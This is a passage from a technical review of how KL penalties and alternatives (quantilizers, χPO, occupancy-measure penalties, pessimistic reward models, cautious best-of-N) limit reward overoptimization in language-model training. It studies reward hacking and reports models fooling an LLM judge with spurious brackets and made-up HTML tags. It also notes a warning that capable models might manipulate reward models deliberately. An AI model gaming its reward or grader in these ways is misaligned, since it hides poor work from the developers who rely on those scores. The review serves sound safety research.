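Rényi divergences never decrease as the order rises, so any policy within the cap also meets the other two limits, and the KL limit is necessarily the loosest of the three. A developer could compensate with a smaller KL limit, but keeping the event's probability below 0.1% would require a limit of about 0.006 nats, and keeping it below two in a million would require about 0.0000004 nats. At a limit of 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, a policy could cause the event every time.

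Some theoretical work on KL penalties also has to assume a cap on the ratio. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* assumes that every policy within a given KL distance has a bounded ratio. In the example, a policy within 0.69 nats has a ratio of 68,200, and the ratio can grow without limit for rarer events.

These are worst cases, since a policy reaches 6.8% only by using its whole KL allowance on this event, and training would do that only if the reward model scored the event far above everything else. A reward between 0 and $R$ also limits the policy, because $Z$ is then at least 1 and the best policy's ratio is at most $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this ratio is about 22,000, and the event's probability can reach about 2%. At $\beta = 0.05$, it can reach 99.8%.

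### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed the *quantilizer*, a decision rule that respects a ratio cap by construction (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people tend to take, ranks them by estimated utility, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, so a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most ten times the base distribution's expected harm. If people's plans for some task cause unmeasured damage of \$50 on average, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses among those plans causes at most \$500 on average.

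A 0.1-quantilizer can have a KL divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats, from its base distribution. It can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 100,000, whereas other policies with the same KL divergence can raise it to about 20%. We can therefore infer little about rare harms from a measured KL divergence unless we also know which outcomes the policy makes more likely, and by how much.

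Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee by splitting an action's true value into a measured part $U$ and an unmeasured part $I$. If $I$ is never positive and averages at least $-k$ under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \frac{k}{q},$$

where the expectation is over the quantilizer's own choices. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal for this kind of problem, because no strategy with the same largest ratio has a better guarantee.

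The guarantee can fail if $I$ is sometimes positive. Suppose half of the base actions have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and the other half an unmeasured harm of 100. These average to zero, so $k = 0$. If the harmful half has slightly higher measured utility, a 0.5-quantilizer picks only harmful actions and loses 100 each time. Carey proves that when unmeasured value can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

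In his experiments on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards, quantilizers earned more true reward than agents that maximized the misleading reward. A quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation only on a hopping-robot task, at $q = 0.01$. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule in the theorem.

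MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer separately to five decisions in a row can make a particular sequence of actions 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. The guarantee does not establish that the base distribution is safe, which is a serious question when the base imitates people.

### When the error has a heavy tail

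The KL bound fails if $e^{\lambda h}$ has an infinite average for every $\lambda$. This happens when $h$ is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential function of $t$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any target average proxy reward, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

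To construct one, choose a threshold $t$ and raise the total probability of responses with rewards above $t$ to $c/t$. These responses each score more than $t$, so together they add roughly $c$ or more to the average. The KL cost is about

$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{c/t}{\Pr_{\mathrm{ref}}(r > t)}.$$

Suppose the probability of a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for every $t \ge 1$, and we want to raise the average reward by at least 10 by producing more responses with rewards above $t$. With $t = 1{,}000$, these responses must make up 1% of the total, which gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, they must make up one in 100,000, and the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The other two limits prevent this. The reward has an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.75, so the same increase requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 133 and a ratio of at least 7.7. If the tail were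 heavy enough to make the variance infinite, the chi-squared limit would not prevent it either.

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as the sum of true quality $V$ and an error $X$. If the error makes the proxy heavy-tailed but quality is light-tailed, some policies within the KL limit earn enormous proxy rewards while their true quality returns to the reference's level, rather than falling far below it. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may find others that score equally well.

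The outcome is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. The factor in the best policy then splits into two:

$$e^{(V+X)/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}.$$

The error's factor does not affect the distribution of $V$, so quality improves exactly as much as if the developer had used the true reward with the same $\beta$. Raising the error only adds to the KL divergence, and it accounts for half of the total if quality and error are both normally distributed with the same variance. Kwa and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ approaches zero, average quality grows without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

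Independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of quality. In one of their examples, quality has a standard normal distribution. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. A developer who accepts only responses with extremely high proxy rewards will mostly get ordinary responses with huge errors, because truly excellent responses are rarer still. Average quality levels off at 1 however high the developer sets the bar. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the middle range higher quality still makes a high score more likely.)

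### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models give heavy-tailed scores, using two open models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses written by a chatbot, Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, as did Starling's scores for the chatbot's responses. Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous because of an outlier.

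Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also ran an automated search for very high-scoring text. The highest-scoring text it found was about 2 points above the average and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chatbot. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chatbot but would gain less than 0.03 points of average reward. With the same 13.35 nats, a policy could produce only responses that score in the top 1 in 630,000 of the chatbot's own.

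These results are reassuring about one way a KL penalty can fail, but they are far from conclusive. A kind of response that occurs once in a million samples would have only about a 1.6% chance of appearing among 16,000. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts. Both tests also measured the whole reward instead of its error, since nobody knows the true quality of these texts. A light-tailed reward suggests a light-tailed error, but heavy tails in the error and the true quality could in principle cancel out.

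The tests also don't show that the error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it isn't, because other researchers have measured overoptimization, which light-tailed and independent errors should prevent. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback works as well as it does. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed case, but it can introduce new errors. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

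### Chi-squared preference optimization

Even a bounded reward can mislead a KL-penalized policy when comparisons are scarce. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, illustrate this with four possible responses and $n$ comparisons between pairs of responses drawn from the reference. Take $n = 1{,}000$:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reward if the learner guesses wrong |
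|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.05% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| Other | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |

The learner is told that one of the two rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which. There is about a 14% chance that neither appears in the data, in which case the learner has to guess. It can't reliably find the good one, but it should at least do about as well as always giving the ordinary response.

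Suppose the guess is wrong. At $\beta = 0.072$, the optimal KL-penalized policy gives the bad response half of the time and loses 0.25 compared with always giving the ordinary one. A weaker penalty makes this worse, and a much stronger one leaves too much probability on the other worthless responses. If we add half the chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty, the policy gives the bad response only 0.8% of the time and loses 0.004, even at the weaker setting $\beta = 0.032$. With the best $\beta$ for each penalty, the losses are about 0.03 for KL alone and 0.003 for the combination. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate example to prove that for some problems no choice of $\beta$ fixes the KL-penalized method.

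The combined penalty works better because it limits the ratio more tightly. For rewards between 0 and $R$, the best policy's ratio is at most $1 + R/\beta$, compared with $e^{R/\beta}$ for KL alone. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the bounds are 11 for the combined penalty and about 22,000 for KL alone.

Their algorithm modifies *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. DPO solves the formula for the KL-penalized policy for the reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, this gives $r = \beta \ln w$, so the policy's own probability ratios imply a reward for every response. DPO then makes these implied rewards fit people's choices by maximizing

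$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \ln \sigma\Big( \beta\, \phi(w_{+}) - \beta\, \phi(w_{-}) \Big), \qquad \phi(w) = \ln w.$$

Here $w_+$ and $w_-$ are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in reward into a predicted probability of preference. *Chi-squared preference optimization* (χPO) replaces $\phi$ with

$$\phi(w) = w + \ln w$$

and clips extreme differences. Under DPO, a response that becomes 100 times as likely has an implied reward of $4.6\beta$. Under χPO the figure is $104.6\beta$, so the data must support a far larger reward to justify the same increase.

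The theorem for χPO is a comparator guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi_c) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{\big(1 + \chi^2(\pi_c \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and $V$ bounds the differences between implied rewards. The bound depends on how far the comparator is from the reference, and other policies that the data barely cover can't make it worse. The main step in the proof is again Cauchy–Schwarz. If a reward model has mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on the reference's responses, its average error on the new policy's responses is at most $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon^2}$. The chi-squared penalty therefore discourages policies on which the error could grow much larger.

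The guarantee assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between the two responses' true rewards. It also assumes that the class of policies contains the best one under the combined penalty. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a similar guarantee if preferences don't have to follow from any reward, for example because people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The best $\beta$ depends on the comparator's unknown coverage. If the developer sets $\beta$ without knowing that coverage, the factor $1+\chi^2$ moves outside the square root.

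The factor $e^{2R}$ is another obstacle, since it is about 7 for $R = 1$ but 22,000 for $R = 5$. The required number of comparisons grows with the square of this factor, so $R = 5$ multiplies it by nearly 500 million. The factor grows this quickly because when people almost always prefer one of two responses, their choices contain little information about how much better it is. Like the safe-improvement theorems for tables of states, the bound shows what the data must cover but would rarely certify an actual model.

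Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a model with one billion parameters. Another model, GPT-4o, judged how often each summary beat a baseline. An epoch is one pass through the training data:

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
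| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO is more tolerant of badly chosen settings, which is useful when a developer can't measure true quality during training, although it too deteriorated after four epochs at $\beta = 0.05$. The same $\beta$ means a stronger penalty in χPO, and its policies stayed closer to the reference, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods would perform at equal distances from the reference.

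### Distance over states

A chatbot that answers a single prompt makes one decision, so the distance between responses captures everything the policy changes. When an agent takes many steps, small changes in its actions can lead to very different situations. Suppose an insulin pump chooses between a lower and a higher dose 1,000 times, and the baseline picks each half of the time. A policy that picks the lower dose 55% of the time differs by only 0.005 nats per decision. But it will give about 550 lower doses, and the baseline would give at least that many in fewer than one run in 1,000.

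Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore measure distance between *occupancy measures*, which record the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state–action pair. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of $\rho > 0$ over the pairs that the reference visits. If the new policy visits no pair that the reference never visits, then

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho} \left( \Delta_{\mathrm{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\, \chi^2} \right),$$

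where $\Delta$ is the improvement over the reference in standard deviations of each reward, and $\chi^2$ is the divergence between the occupancy measures. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, the proxy must improve by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any true improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can provide such a bound when decisions come in sequence.

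They tested this in simulations, including one of glucose control in which the proxy reward overemphasized the cost of insulin. The reference policy had a true reward of −72,600, and training without a penalty lowered it to −599,000. The best chi-squared penalty on actions gave −74,800, no better than the reference, but the best one on state–action pairs gave −47,600. In all four environments with sequential decisions, the best penalty on state–action pairs beat the best penalty on actions. The researchers chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have.

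The advantage of chi-squared over KL was less consistent. In a simulated pandemic, the best penalty was KL on states. For a chatbot, where measuring distance on states or on actions gives the same result, chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the reference. The 0.13 gap between chi-squared and KL is weak evidence that chi-squared is better, because KL's score varied by 0.27 across seeds.

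Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper bound by taking the worst case over every true reward with the assumed correlation:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{true}} \ge \rho\, \Delta_{\mathrm{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, \sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\mathrm{proxy}}^2}.$$

If the proxy improves by 0.8 standard deviations in the example above, this bound guarantees a true improvement of 0.28, compared with 0.25 from the earlier bound. Both bounds become positive at the same point, so they guarantee improvement for the same policies, but the new bound guarantees a larger improvement.

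Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly in a large environment, so neither bound can be used directly. Both groups train a neural network to distinguish the new policy's state–action pairs from the reference's, and use its output to estimate the ratio. Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained this network too little, so its policies still visited pairs that the reference never did. More training reduced these visits. In the pandemic and glucose simulations the network detected none, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare events. If an event happens ten times in 10,000 steps of the new policy and never in 10,000 steps of the reference, the true ratio could be anything from about 3 to infinity. The event's contribution to the chi-squared divergence could therefore be negligible or infinite.

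## Does a KL penalty stop language models from exploiting a learned reward?

Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. The model gives each response a score, and training adjusts it so that the difference between two scores predicts which response people choose. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The developers then freeze the reward model and use it to optimize a language model's responses. In reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO or GRPO, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-N sampling is simpler. It draws N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model.

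Both methods favor responses that the reward model overrates. The proven bounds on KL divergence still allow serious harm, so only experiments can show how much a KL penalty helps in practice.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Asking people to judge quality at every stage of training would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

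The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two simple formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$, quality peaks at about 43 samples and returns to its starting level at about 180,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance.

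Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably raising the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the model from its recent version, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained.

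Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the overoptimization formula for reinforcement learning to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4 to judge quality. The formula's error was roughly half that of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for response length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

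How far a model can usefully move depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze a simplified problem in which the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, they prove that the average gain is at most

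$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the probability that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. If $p = 0.01$ and $M = 300{,}000$, the logarithm is 8.7, so a budget above 8.7 nats cannot raise the ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only from 4.2 to 4.7 standard deviations.

Their experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. A curve in $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but the returns from more data clearly diminish. The theorem explains this ceiling better than it explains the decline in quality. The proxy in the theorem's construction is the best possible estimate given the data, so optimizing it harder never lowers expected quality, but real proxies also have systematic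 errors.

### How much reward a given distance allows

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the largest gain in a reward that any method can achieve at a given KL divergence. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, and averaging under both policies, gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r] = \beta \left[ \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \right].$$

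In the earlier example, only one response earns a reward of 1, and the best policy at $\beta = 0.2$ raises its probability from 1% to 60%. Expected reward therefore rises by 0.59, which matches the formula, since the two divergences are 2.09 and 0.86 nats and $0.2 \times (2.09 + 0.86) = 0.59$. If rewards are normally distributed, the formula reduces to $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. A developer can estimate the limit before training by sampling responses from the reference and reweighting them.

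Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. Best-of-N came close to the limit at every distance, while PPO, GRPO and DPO stayed well below it. Best-of-N needed nearly 10,000 samples per prompt to match the limit at the largest distances, which would be impractical for a deployed chatbot.

This limit applies to whichever reward the developer optimizes, so a method can reach it and still produce bad responses. If the reward model overrates a response by 0.5 points, the error alone multiplies the response's weight by $e^{0.5/\beta}$, which is about 12 at $\beta = 0.2$ and about 150 at $\beta = 0.1$.

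### Where developers keep the penalty

A KL penalty is still common for learned rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues (December 2026) list reinforcement learning with a KL constraint and best-of-N as the two most common approaches to alignment. Practice is more divided when a program can check the answer, as it can for many mathematics problems. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the penalty for such tasks, while those of Kimi K2 kept it to stabilize training. All three are open-weight models from 2025, so current practice for closed models may differ.

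The main reason to drop the penalty is that it slows learning and keeps the model close to its starting point. The penalty is also less necessary when a program scores responses by comparing the final answer with the correct one. Such a program works equally well on unfamiliar responses, whereas a reward model becomes less reliable as responses move away from its training data.

Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on grade-school mathematics problems illustrate the difference. They trained two small models, rewarding correct answers as determined either by a program or by another language model acting as judge. Both setups also gave some reward for correct formatting. The table shows true accuracy on test problems:

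| Training | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the program provided the reward, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and made little difference to the larger one's. When the judge provided the reward, the larger model's accuracy collapsed without a penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw models fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer.

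Automatic checks have weaknesses too. Without a KL penalty, the smaller model optimized the formatting reward at the expense of correct answers. In another experiment, on harder mathematics problems, a model trained without the penalty kept improving on the easiest questions after the first 250 steps but got worse on the hardest.

### Resetting the reference

A compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current model. If every round of training reaches the best policy for its reference, the policy after $k$ rounds is

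$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/(\beta/k)} .$$

If each round is trained to completion, $k$ rounds with resets are therefore equivalent to one round with the penalty divided by $k$. In the example of the 1% response, a second round at $\beta = 0.2$ raises its probability from 60% to 99.6%, which is the probability it would reach after a single round at $\beta = 0.1$.

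The equivalence is a problem for safety because each round's penalty limits only the distance from the previous model, and these distances add up. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and $\beta = 0.3$, one round can make a response at most 28 times as likely as under the original reference. After five rounds, the maximum is about 17 million times.

Real training doesn't reach the best policy, however, and resets did more than weaken the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and used a separate gold reward model to compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. Resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for one model and from 54.1% to 70.2% for another, but made no real difference for the strongest, which stayed at about 82%. Training with a weaker penalty and no resets reached a similar proxy score but a much lower gold score. Gradually reducing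 the penalty helped, but less than resets.

### Penalizing steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues think that resets work because they give the policy time to settle in regions where small changes to it barely affect its reward. After every reset, the gradient first grew and then shrank. As it shrank, the proxy became better at predicting the gold model's preferences between the policy's own responses.

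Their theory explains why a steep reward is suspicious. Suppose two responses are so similar that their true rewards can differ by at most 0.1, but the proxy scores them 2 points apart. The proxy must then be wrong about at least one of them. Training that avoids such steep places should therefore avoid some of the proxy's errors. This suggests penalizing the gradient directly:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) - \gamma \left\| \nabla J_{\mathrm{proxy}}(\pi) \right\|^2 .$$

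The gradient $\nabla J_{\mathrm{proxy}}$ measures how quickly the average proxy reward changes with the model's parameters, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply the penalty, the algorithm calculates the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny step along it, recalculates it and uses the difference between the two gradients. The extra calculation takes little time compared with generating responses.

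In the mathematics experiments, the gradient penalty gave the best accuracy in all four columns of the table. The comparison with KL is somewhat uneven, because the researchers tuned neither penalty's strength but tried a second learning rate for the gradient penalty only. They tuned both methods on general instructions, where another language model compared the responses with reference answers. For their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the win rate was 44.2% with no penalty, 52.8% with a KL penalty, 49.2% with resets and 59.2% with the gradient penalty. They repeated the procedure three times for a model half that size. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty each time, but resets did best when the reward model was most accurate.

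The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, but a language model chooses among discrete words. The proof also does not cover errors that are the same over a wide region. If a reward model gives every long answer two extra points, similar long answers get similar scores, and the gradient does not reveal the mistake. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could steer training toward such errors, though they did not observe this.

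### A pessimistic reward model

Instead of restricting the policy, developers can lower the reward wherever the data permit a lower one. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET. It starts from an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to solve

$$\min_{r} \max_{\pi}\; \left\{ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r] + c\, L(r) \right\},$$

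where $L(r)$ measures how badly the reward model predicts people's recorded choices and $c$ is the weight on fitting them. In each round, the current reward model picks the best of 64 sampled responses. Training then lowers the scores of these winners relative to ordinary responses, as far as the recorded choices allow. If the data clearly show that a winner is good, lowering its score makes $L(r)$ worse, so the score stays high.

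Xu and colleagues bound how far the learned policy can fall short of any best-of-N policy that the data cover well, provided the class of reward models contains the true reward. As with chi-squared preference optimization, the bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

They tested the method on Reddit summaries, using PPO with and without a KL penalty. Another language model judged how often the results beat summaries written by people:

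| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward but improved the one trained on the pessimistic reward, so a large KL divergence does not always mean low quality. The two best win rates are nearly equal, so on this task PET replaced the KL penalty without clearly improving on it. The gain was larger in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. PET scored 98.3 on that task, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with an ordinary reward and a KL penalty.

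### Ensembles that share a mistake

Developers can also make the reward more cautious by training several reward models and using their average or lowest score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are independent and cancel out on average, averaging the scores of $n$ models yields a policy whose true quality approaches what the developer would get from optimizing the true reward. The gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

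But developers usually fine-tune all the models in an ensemble from the same base model on similar data, so the models' errors tend to be correlated. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 1. Averaging ten models reduces it to 0.32 if the errors are independent, but only to 0.74 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Even with infinitely many models, it would still be 0.71. Optimizing against the ensemble then converges on the policy that is best for the shared, mistaken reward.

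Using the lowest score from several reward models doesn't correct an error they all share. If every model overrates a confident tone by at least 1 point, the lowest score is also at least 1 point too high. Measuring disagreement among the models doesn't reveal the error either, because they share it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this argument to explain Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that ensembles reduce the exploitation of reward models but do not eliminate it.

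### Choosing cautiously among N answers

Pessimism can also guide the choice among sampled answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) applies a chi-squared penalty to best-of-N. The probability of picking an answer is then proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and answers below the threshold are never picked. If four answers score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0, and the penalty gives a threshold of 0.43, the method picks the last three with probabilities of 8%, 21% and 71%. Ordinary best-of-N always picks the last.

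Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report that this keeps quality from falling as N grows but seldom beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N. They argue that it is too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

Their own method, *caution*, estimates how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the language model. The network should do this poorly on unfamiliar answers, so the method subtracts a multiple of its squared error from the reward. They tested it with up to 512 answers per question from a model with 3 billion parameters. The small network had learned only from grade-school mathematics:

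| Test | Selection by | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| | Reward and caution | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| | Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| Harder mathematics | Reward | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| | Reward and caution | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| | Caution alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| General reasoning | Reward | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| | Reward and caution | 18.5% | 11.0% |
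| | Caution alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the decline on the first and third tests. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward worked best, probably because the reward model was unreliable there. Part of caution's benefit seems to come from favoring the familiar format of ordinary answers. On one question, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was wordy, wrong and not in the required format, and caution moved it nearly to the bottom. On another, caution moved a short, correctly formatted right answer from near the bottom to the top.

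The penalty is not calibrated to the error in the learned reward. Larger networks reproduced the features more accurately but were worse at detecting unusual answers, because they could reproduce the features of those answers too. Whatever the network's size, a wrong answer that looks ordinary would receive a small penalty.

### Averages and rare failures

The evidence is fairly consistent that optimizing an ordinary reward model without restraint can severely reduce the average quality of a language model's output, and that a KL penalty usually prevents the worst of the decline. Several other methods do as well or better in small-scale tests.

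All of these experiments measured averages, such as a mean gold score, a win rate or an accuracy. Suppose training improves ordinary responses by one standard deviation but makes one response in 10,000 worse by 100 standard deviations. The average still improves by 0.99 standard deviations, so the training would pass a test of average quality. Win rates can hide severe failures even when those failures are common. As Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out, a response that starts with a refusal and then gives harmful instructions may beat one that gives the instructions directly, but it is still unacceptable.

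Larger tests would help only if they checked for the right failures. If 1,000 responses contain no severe failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Aouad and colleagues sampled about a million responses, enough to reveal much rarer events, but they used only 128 prompts and measured only the responses' scores. A gold model is also a learned reward model, so it might give a dangerous response a high score.

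The measured KL divergences provide little reassurance about rare events. Xu and colleagues' policy with the ordinary reward and a KL penalty was 9.2 nats from the reference. At that distance, an event that the reference causes once in a million responses could, in the worst case, occur 71% of the time. The policy without the penalty was at 114 nats, where the event could occur every time. Removing the penalty therefore gave up a guarantee that was already very weak. Nothing suggests that either policy came near its worst case, but the win rates would not show it if one had.

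The language models in these experiments had at most about 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that their formulas may not hold for models that can.

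## Can pessimism prevent harms that nobody has specified?

Shields and tests of average quality do little to prevent a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. Cohen and Hutter designed an idealized agent for this problem in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). The agent needs no description of the harm, because it considers a huge number of ways in which an unfamiliar action might lead to a bad outcome.

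### A pessimist with a mentor

The agent has a countable set of *world-models*. Each gives the probability of the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a prior probability for every model and updates it by Bayes' rule. It also has a mentor, such as a human expert, who can choose an action on its behalf. At every step, the agent does the following:

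1. It keeps the most probable world-models until their total probability exceeds a level $\beta$, such as 95%.
2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value among these models. This value is the *pessimistic value*.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world.
4. If the result exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its pessimistic policy.

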